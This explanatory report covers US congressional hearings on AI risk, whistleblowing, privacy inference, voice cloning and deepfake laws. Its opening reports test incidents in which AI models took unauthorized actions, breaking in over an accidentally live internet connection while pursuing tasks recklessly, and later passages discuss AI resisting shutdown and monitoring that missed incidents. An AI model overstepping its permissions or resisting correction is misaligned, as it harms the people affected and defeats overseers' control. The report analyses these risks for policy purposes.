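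In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that covered a fourth case. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The company judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these cases from one in which Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions, but with internet access that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had deliberately given it.

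Anthropic ran these tests without the cyber safeguards it adds to released models, so whether Russell's rule would have required a recall depends on what counts as the system. If the rule covers the underlying model, the company would have had to withdraw the products built on it, but if it covers only the product with its safeguards, the incidents did not break the rule. The first reading fits Russell's argument better, since he was worried about what the model itself would do. But it would also punish a company for testing its models without their safeguards, which is a good way to find dangers.

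The incidents also show the limits of a shutdown mechanism. Anthropic found the first three cases by reviewing transcripts, too late to stop them. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth. A wider search of 481 million found no more. If a company can overlook a break-in that has already happened, it will have trouble proving that none will happen in future. Anthropic did agree to an independent investigation by the evaluator METR, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

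A recall rule by itself could discourage this kind of search, because a company that found a violation might lose its product. Blumenthal asked the 2023 witnesses whether AI companies should have to report serious failures, as airlines report accidents. All three agreed, and Russell added that reporting had to come before recall.

### Bengio's four factors

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) estimated that human-level AI was between a few years and a couple of decades away. He had previously expected it to take a few decades to a century. He worried that it could arrive in five years, because governments would probably need longer than that to prepare.

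He described loss of control much as Russell did. A system that can reach its goal only if it keeps running has a reason to resist being turned off. He compared writing a goal to writing a contract. Nobody can list every circumstance in advance, so the other party can follow the wording while defeating its purpose. Lawmakers can usually close a loophole after someone exploits it, but with a superhuman system the first exploit might do irreparable harm.

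Bengio named four conditions for major harm, each of which governments could influence:

| Factor | What it means | Examples of his proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who can use or alter a powerful system, and under what oversight | Licenses for companies and people |
| Alignment | Whether the system acts as its operators intend and in line with society's values | Independent audits; bans on powerful systems that are not convincingly safe |
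| Intellectual power | The strength of its algorithms, computing power and data | Registration of systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power |
| Scope of action | How much it can affect, directly or through people | Limits on internet access and tools |

The scheme is useful because a government can reduce the danger without first solving alignment. A badly aligned system that controls only a building's heating can do much less damage than one that controls weapons. But companies have reason to widen access and scope, since customers will pay for a system that can act for them.

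Besides regulation, Bengio asked for safety spending to match what the world spends on making AI more capable. He also wanted laboratories to develop defenses against rogue AI, because some people would ignore any rules. The laboratories would be non-profit and highly secure, and several countries would host them under joint oversight. He suggested starting with the G7 or the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Spreading the work across countries would bring in different approaches and protect it if one of the governments stopped being democratic. He acknowledged that researchers would have to use AI carefully in this work, or they might create a rogue AI themselves.

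Bengio told Blumenthal that the right regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". He attributed the figure to his own calculations but did not explain them at the hearing, and his written testimony does not include it. He also gave no starting probability, which matters because a fall from 10 percent to 0.1 percent would justify far more expense than a fall from one in a million to one in 100 million. The figure is best taken as a sign of how much he thought regulation could help.

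Bengio had long championed open-source software but doubted that companies should keep releasing large trained models for anyone to download. Training one might cost $100 million, he said, while adapting it to produce propaganda or deepfakes would be cheap. He wanted the government to define which models were dangerous and to require careful evaluation before release. Amodei shared his concern about where open releases were heading but thought the models released so far posed fairly limited risks. Amodei's company sold access to closed models, so he stood to gain from restrictions on open ones. Bengio, who had no such product, worried that restrictions would concentrate power and proposed requiring many of the licensed organizations to work for the public benefit.

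### What former insiders told senators

On September 17, 2024, the committee heard from people who had worked inside the companies. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman. William Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI researching how to control AI systems. Margaret Mitchell had worked on AI ethics at Google before joining Hugging Face, which hosts open models. David Evan Harris had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Meta.

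The witnesses disagreed most about AGI. Toner said that many people in the leading companies expected it within 10 or 20 years and some within one to three, but she did not claim to know when it would arrive. Saunders thought it could plausibly arrive in three years and put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous in about that time at 10 percent or more. Mitchell said she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for a machine. She preferred systems built for specific tasks, which researchers can test more rigorously. Harris told senators that the date might not matter much, because they needed the same policies either way.

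The four witnesses largely agreed about company incentives. Toner described a safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up jointly. According to the Tech Policy Press transcript, Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. Saunders said OpenAI often chose a release date first and then fitted the safety work into the time left. Mitchell and Harris said safety staff rarely rise to positions where they could change this because nobody can prove at a performance review that they prevented a disaster. When Hawley asked whether Altman's 2023 account of OpenAI's safety process was accurate, Toner said one could fairly describe the company's work that way, but the question was who decided how much of that work was enough.

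Saunders testified that, for long periods, he and hundreds of other OpenAI employees could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. If that is right, Bengio's limits on access would have achieved little, however carefully the government chose whom to license.

Mitchell and Harris differed on open models. Harris opposed exempting them from AI laws because a developer can never take back a released model. Mitchell described options between open and closed, such as a host requiring users to identify themselves or complete training before they download a model. Such checks can deter casual misuse, but they do not stop an approved user from passing on a copy.

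### Who can report a danger that is not a crime?

When Saunders left OpenAI, he learned that he would lose his equity unless he signed an agreement not to criticize the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign. The company backed down after press coverage.

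Toner pointed out that whistleblower laws usually protect people who report a violation, but releasing a poorly tested AI model may not break any law. Saunders asked for protection for people who report serious risks to society as well as suspected crimes, and for a government contact who understood the subject. Mitchell wanted an agency that employees could call for advice before they risked their jobs.

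Senator Chuck Grassley, the Judiciary Committee's chair, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people at AI companies who warn of a "substantial and specific" threat to national security or to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. This is very close to what Saunders requested. Sayidali and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 sets a much higher threshold for safety disclosures, which must concern a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. An employee who spots a fault early may be unable to show that it could do that much harm.

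MeriTalk reported that the bill had sponsors from both parties, including Hawley and Klobuchar. It went to the health and labor committee, and 22 groups urged that committee's chair to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. As of August 20, 2026, the protections were still a proposal.

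### The forecasts in late 2026

Some of Russell's technical doubts were soon out of date. In 2023 he wrote that language models could not deliberate at length before answering, struggled with complex plans and failed at adding long numbers. Fourteen months later, Saunders told senators about OpenAI's o1, which reasons through many steps before it answers. OpenAI's models had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming contest to winning a gold medal. By late 2026, models often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Russell had also seen no sign of how language models could match scientific achievements such as building a gravitational wave detector. Success at programming does not settle that doubt, because the detector depended on centuries of advances in physics.

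Russell's claim that more data and computing power would probably not produce AGI by themselves has held up better. Companies also changed their training methods and gave models tools. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains in capability. But Russell seems to have overestimated how much the missing advances would differ from existing methods. He had declined to predict when researchers would make those advances, and had warned against complacency.

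Amodei told senators in 2023 that within two to three years AI might supply all the missing steps for making biological weapons. In May 2025, his company, Anthropic, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. This precaution suggests that his warning was reasonable, although it came from his own company and did not prove that the model could provide such help.

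The AGI forecasts are harder to judge because Bengio's range extends into the 2040s and Saunders's three years end in September 2027. Recent progress has made the earlier dates in both forecasts more plausible. The 2026 break-ins support the first half of Russell's argument about loss of control, that a capable system can do harm while pursuing the task people gave it. They are weaker evidence for the second half, that such a system resists correction, because Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases.

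### Did this draw attention from present harms?

Some researchers thought that warnings like Russell's and Bengio's were a problem. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell published a statement against an open letter, signed by both men, that called for a pause in training the strongest models. The four researchers argued that imagined future dangers distracted people from what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and taking data without consent. They said that talk of powerful digital minds also obscured the responsibility of the people who built the systems.

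In partial reply, Harris told senators that he had attended conferences at Russell's Berkeley lab with hundreds of computer scientists worried about human extinction, and found that they wanted nearly the same policies as he did: liability, licensing, registration and labels for AI-made content. The July 2023 transcript also shows that senators spent much of their time on present harms. Hawley asked about Kenyan contractors who earned $1.46 to $3.74 an hour screening violent and sexual material for ChatGPT, Klobuchar about scams, and Blackburn about musicians' livelihoods.

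The policies overlap only partly, however. A registration rule that applies above a certain amount of computing power does not help someone unfairly rejected by a small hiring program. The main federal proposals of late 2026 concern the most capable models, so the critics had reason to fear that older problems would get less attention. The 2023 testimony may have contributed to this focus, but the break-ins of 2026 gave Congress a more immediate reason for it.

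## How does AI worsen privacy loss, fraud and deepfakes?

Much of the harm that worries privacy and fraud specialists does not require a frontier model. On July 11, 2024, Ryan Calo described to the Senate Commerce Committee how companies use AI to learn things that customers never told them. Hany Farid described to the committee on November 19 how criminals use AI to copy people's voices and faces.

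### What a shopping basket reveals

Calo (2024), in *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record*, argued that AI worsens privacy in three ways. Developers want more training data, so they scrape the web and keep customer records indefinitely. Software can then infer intimate facts from patterns in ordinary records. Companies can use these facts to get more money or attention from people who cannot see what is happening.

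His best-known example is the retailer Target. Charles Duhigg reported in the New York Times Magazine in 2012 that Target's statisticians began with women who had joined its baby registry and given their due dates. The statisticians looked for products that these women bought and other shoppers did not, such as large amounts of unscented lotion and, early in pregnancy, calcium, magnesium and zinc supplements. They used purchases of about 25 products to give any shopper a pregnancy score and an estimated due date. Target could then send baby coupons to women who had not told it they were pregnant. Because some women found this unsettling, the company mixed in offers for unrelated products such as lawn mowers so that the baby coupons would look random.

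A woman in this position can no longer choose whom to tell and when. Someone else in her home may see the coupons first, and an employer or insurer with similar records could act on the same guess.

Privacy laws built on notice and consent do little to help her. She may have agreed to let Target record her purchases, but no notice could have warned her about a pattern that the statisticians had not yet found. Her refusal would not have stopped them from finding it, because they learned it from other women. Many laws also give extra protection to specific types of sensitive data, such as health records. Lotion purchases are not among them, and a category broad enough to include them would cover nearly everything.

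Calo also overstated a 2013 study, co-authored by Eric Horvitz, when he wrote that companies could diagnose postpartum depression from parents' Twitter activity with 83 percent accuracy. The study used the tweets of 376 new mothers to predict which of them would change markedly in mood and behavior, not to diagnose depression, and it reached 80 to 83 percent accuracy only with two or three weeks of tweets from after the birth. His broader argument is less affected, since an advertiser could exploit a rough guess about a mother's mood.

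A company that can make such guesses can also raise a price when a customer is least able to refuse. At the hearing, Calo imagined a streaming service that notices when a parent making dinner needs a film both children will watch, and charges more for it. He also gave a real example, Uber, which had studied whether riders with a dying phone battery would accept higher fares. Uber's head of economic research said in 2016 that the company did not use battery level to set prices. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's chair, gave better evidence in a written question included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025). Researchers had found that the dating app Tinder charged Americans from $4.99 to $26.99 for the same service, and that older people tended to pay more.

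Calo asked Congress for three rules. The first was data minimization, which Hartzog had also recommended. The second was a broader definition of covered data, so that a company that infers a sensitive fact would have the same duties as one that collects it. The third would bar companies from using data against the people it describes. He told Senator John Hickenlooper that the law lets shoppers choose how much fat is in their milk but not how much arsenic.

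He considered the rule on inferences the clearest of the three, but a company might avoid it. A system can learn to show crib advertisements to certain shoppers without labeling anyone "pregnant," so its owner could say that it inferred nothing. The rule against misuse would matter more in such a case because it depends on what happened to the customer. That rule is similar to Hartzog's duty of loyalty, and Congress would have the same difficulty specifying which sales tactics it forbids.

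### Would a privacy law help small companies or large ones?

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute and a former adviser to the FTC, told the Senate Commerce Committee that a privacy law would also be a competition law. In her view, good data is scarce, and the largest companies collect it through products that people can hardly avoid. OpenAI had reportedly trained on YouTube videos, and Google, which owns YouTube, could add material from Gmail and Google Drive. A rule limiting data to the purpose for which it was collected would prevent a company from pooling everything it holds to train AI. Kak also expected the high cost of AI to push companies back toward surveillance-based advertising, since they had not found another way to make AI profitable.

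Morgan Reed, president of the App Association, predicted the opposite. He said large companies already have the data and their customers' permission to use it, so strict new rules would mainly stop others from catching up. Reed spoke for small developers, though Bloomberg had reported in 2022 that more than half of his group's money came from Apple.

Europe's experience gives Reed some support. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology vendors just after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, and that the vendor market became 17 percent more concentrated. Websites dropped small vendors and kept Google. Kak answered that a good law would restrict what a company does with its own customers' data as well as what it buys or shares. That could work only if the limits cover data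 that companies already hold.

Reed did want a federal law, provided that it had strong preemption, which would override state laws on the same subject. By then, 19 or 20 states had general privacy laws, depending on the count. He described a bike shop in Nevada that sends a tire offer to customers from five other states and has to know the small-business exemption in each. He also wanted tight limits on private lawsuits because, he said, a small firm will pay a $50,000 demand if fighting the case would cost $150,000.

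Calo agreed with much of this. He told Senator Roger Wicker that federal law would ideally set a minimum and let states go further, but that companies would find it very difficult to run large global systems differently in each state. Federal preemption would protect more people if the national rules were as strict as California's, but weak rules would take protection away from Californians. Reed favored Virginia's law, one of the more business-friendly state laws, as a model.

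Reed also objected to blanket bans on sensitive inferences, because health agencies use such inferences to find people who lack food or medical care. Calo wanted inferred facts to carry the same obligations as collected ones, but he had not asked for a ban. He said AI that finds patterns in medical records could improve breast cancer treatment.

The bill under discussion was the American Privacy Rights Act, which Cantwell had drafted with Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican. It combined data minimization with preemption of state laws and a private right of action. Reed complained that its exemption for small businesses left them subject to every state law. Cruz said it gave the FTC too much power and regulated algorithms "under the guise of civil rights." The House version had already dropped its main civil rights and algorithm provisions in June. It lost the support of civil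 rights groups as a result but did not win over Republican leaders, and a House committee canceled its vote on June 27, two weeks before Calo testified. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

In late 2026 the United States still appears to have no general privacy law. It has separate federal statutes for areas such as health records and children's data, a growing number of state laws, and the FTC's power to punish unfair or deceptive conduct. That power can be effective. Calo and Cantwell had both complained that General Motors shared data on customers' driving habits. The data reached insurers and sometimes led to higher premiums, including a 21 percent increase for one Seattle man. The FTC later barred the company for five years from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies. But the agency acted only after a newspaper had exposed the practice, and its order applies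 only to General Motors.

### How to copy a person

Farid (2024), in *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, explained how AI produces fake images. In an early method, one program turns random pixels into a face, and a second compares it with real photographs and reports whether it can tell the difference. They repeat this until the second program can no longer distinguish the fake. Newer image generators learn from billions of captioned pictures. Developers gradually cover each picture with visual noise and train the model to reverse the process. The model can then turn pure noise into a picture that fits a written description.

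Impersonating a particular person takes very little material. About 30 seconds of speech is enough to clone a voice. A lip-sync deepfake changes the mouth in a real video to match new audio, and a face swap puts one person's face on another's body. Someone can also animate a single photograph by moving and speaking in front of a camera.

In a 2022 experiment, Sophie Nightingale and Farid tested whether people could tell real faces from AI-generated ones. They showed 315 people 128 faces each, drawn from 400 real and 400 generated ones. The participants were right 48 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A second group of 219 people, who were trained and told after each answer whether they were right, reached 59 percent.

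Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Farid then studied voices in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025). They played listeners pairs of clips and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, listeners thought it was the same person about 80 percent of the time. In a separate test, they correctly identified a cloned voice as AI only about 60 percent of the time. These listeners were calm and knew that some voices were fake. A frightened parent on a bad phone line would probably do worse, although a parent also knows their child's voice far better than the listeners knew these strangers' voices.

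Criminals had already used this. Farid described a Hong Kong finance worker who paid $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer, and a mother who got a call demanding $50,000 for her daughter, who was safe at home. He also cited a survey of 16,000 people in 10 countries, in which 2.2 percent said they were victims of sexual deepfakes or similar images made or shared without consent. He thought the true figure was higher because many victims do not know they are victims.

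Deepfakes also help people deny things that really happened, which researchers call the liar's dividend. After a fatal Tesla crash, the driver's family cited a recording of Elon Musk praising the safety of the company's self-driving technology. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument, but making it took the lawyers almost no effort.

### What detectors and labels can do

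Farid told senators that software could identify fakes circulating online with 90 to 95 percent accuracy "on a good day." When nearly everything people post is real, most of the items such software flags would be genuine. If one upload in 1,000 were fake, a detector that is right 95 percent of the time would catch 950 of the 1,000 fakes in a million uploads. It would also flag 49,950 genuine items, so about 98 percent of its alarms would be false. Detection is more useful to a bank or newsroom that can examine one suspicious file carefully.

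For the whole internet, Farid preferred provenance, a verifiable record of where a file came from and how it was changed. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2025), he recommended that an AI company attach a written label to the file, hide a watermark in the picture or sound itself, and keep a digital fingerprint of the content on its own computers. If someone strips out the label and watermark, the company can still match the content to the fingerprint and label it again.

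Labeling works only if other companies look for the label and show it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with standard provenance data to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told users that it was not real. Criminals can also choose tools that add no labels. Farid said in a written answer that he knew of no obvious way to keep users from easily bypassing labels on the output of open-source systems. He warned that labels on some fakes could give people false confidence in unlabeled ones.

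Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights group WITNESS, supported provenance at the Commerce Committee's transparency hearing in September 2023, but warned that it could become a tool of surveillance if it recorded who made a video. A government could use that record to find the person who filmed police violence. Gregory wanted the data to show how a piece of media was made without identifying the maker. This conflicts with another of Farid's proposals, that AI services verify their customers' identities, as banks do, so that investigators could trace illegal fakes. The conflict is smaller if Congress limits identity checks to tools that imitate real people and exempts cameras.

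Calo and Farid disagreed about whether a privacy law would help. Calo wrote that it could keep companies from reusing personal data for harmful purposes. Farid told Senator Marsha Blackburn that it would not have stopped voice cloning, because a stranger in a café can record enough of someone's voice. He seems right about cloning, but scammers also need to know whom to call and what to say. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports pointed out at the same hearing that data brokers sell the names of relatives and details of where people have been. A privacy law could make a cloned voice less convincing by keeping that information from the caller.

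### Everyone who profits

Farid wanted to hold companies responsible at every step between the maker of a fake and its victim.

| Who | What Farid wanted from them |
|---|---|
| AI researchers | Consider likely abuse before publishing code |
| AI companies | Label output, block illegal requests and know their customers |
| Social media platforms | Share a database of known intimate images so that nobody can post them again |
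| Advertisers and payment companies | Stop doing business with sites that profit from abuse |
| Search and hosting companies | Stop helping people find or run such sites |

He also criticized his own university, Berkeley, where researchers had released image software that someone soon turned into DeepNude, a program that produced fake nude pictures of clothed women. He put the main responsibility for voice cloning on AI companies that let customers copy anyone's voice after ticking a box to say they have permission. He thought telephone companies, which had not stopped ordinary spam calls, were unlikely to stop AI fraud.

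Farid disclosed in a written answer that he had a financial interest in the subject, having co-founded GetReal Labs, which sells deepfake detection. But his testimony did not favor the company much, since he told senators that detection alone was inadequate and that consumers should not have to rely on it.

When he testified to the House in October 2019, he spoke mainly about social media companies, which he blamed for responding slowly to child abuse images and for promoting harmful material to keep users' attention. Deepfakes were one concern among several. By 2024 they were his main subject, and he blamed the companies that made and financed the tools as well as those that spread the results. He still argued that companies tolerate abuse while it is good for business, and he therefore still wanted Congress to narrow Section 230.

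He was more cautious about political fakes, since it is not illegal for a politician to lie. He expected court challenges to new state laws against election deepfakes. In August 2025 a federal judge ruled against two such laws in California, one because of Section 230 and the other on free speech grounds.

### From election fakes to intimate images

On April 16, 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee's technology subcommittee held a hearing on elections. New Hampshire's secretary of state, David Scanlan, testified about a robocall that had used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the state's primary. The other three witnesses ran companies that sold voice cloning or deepfake detection. Two weeks later, the committee's intellectual property subcommittee heard from the musician FKA twigs and others about a draft of the NO FAKES Act, which would give people control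 over digital copies of their voice and likeness.

By the hearing on May 21, 2025, the focus had largely shifted from elections to performers, children and victims of sexual deepfakes. The country singer Martina McBride testified alongside Brookman and representatives of the recording industry, YouTube and an anti-exploitation group. Consumer Reports had recently tested six voice-cloning products and found that four lacked adequate technical safeguards against copying someone's voice without consent. This finding supported Farid's complaint about tick boxes.

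President Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act two days earlier. The law makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Offenders face up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find copies. The FTC enforces this duty.

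Dorota Mani, who testified with Farid, showed why images need to be removed quickly. Boys at her 14-year-old daughter's school had made sexual deepfakes of the girl and her classmates, and the school said it could do little without a law. Mani knew another family that had spent eight months asking Snapchat to remove an image. Snapchat removed it within about a day after Cruz personally intervened.

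A short deadline also encourages platforms to delete content before checking it. When Cruz asked Calo about the bill in 2024, Calo supported it but suggested a "reasonable" deadline and a provision to deter bad-faith complaints. Congress kept the 48-hour deadline and added no penalty for false requests. In November 2024, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative joined Microsoft in urging Congress to pass the bill. In April 2025, it welcomed the criminal ban but said the removal system was open to misuse.

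The act covers the person who publishes an image and the platform that hosts it, but not the company whose tool made it. That gap became obvious in January 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced large numbers of sexualized images of real women and children. Fourteen months earlier, Farid had named Grok as a system released without proper guardrails. The Senate responded to the images by unanimously passing the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue over sexual deepfakes.

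The NO FAKES Act would go further by letting people sue companies that offer products designed mainly to make unauthorized copies of a voice or likeness, as well as those who make or spread the copies. Platforms would have to remove copies after a complaint. At the April 2024 hearing, Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association warned that a carelessly written law could apply to films like *Forrest Gump*, which puts its hero beside real historical figures. The bill has exceptions for news, documentaries and parody, but a platform that receives a complaint may find it cheaper to remove a parody than to defend it. Senators reintroduced the bill in April 2025 with YouTube's support, but it does not appear to have become law.
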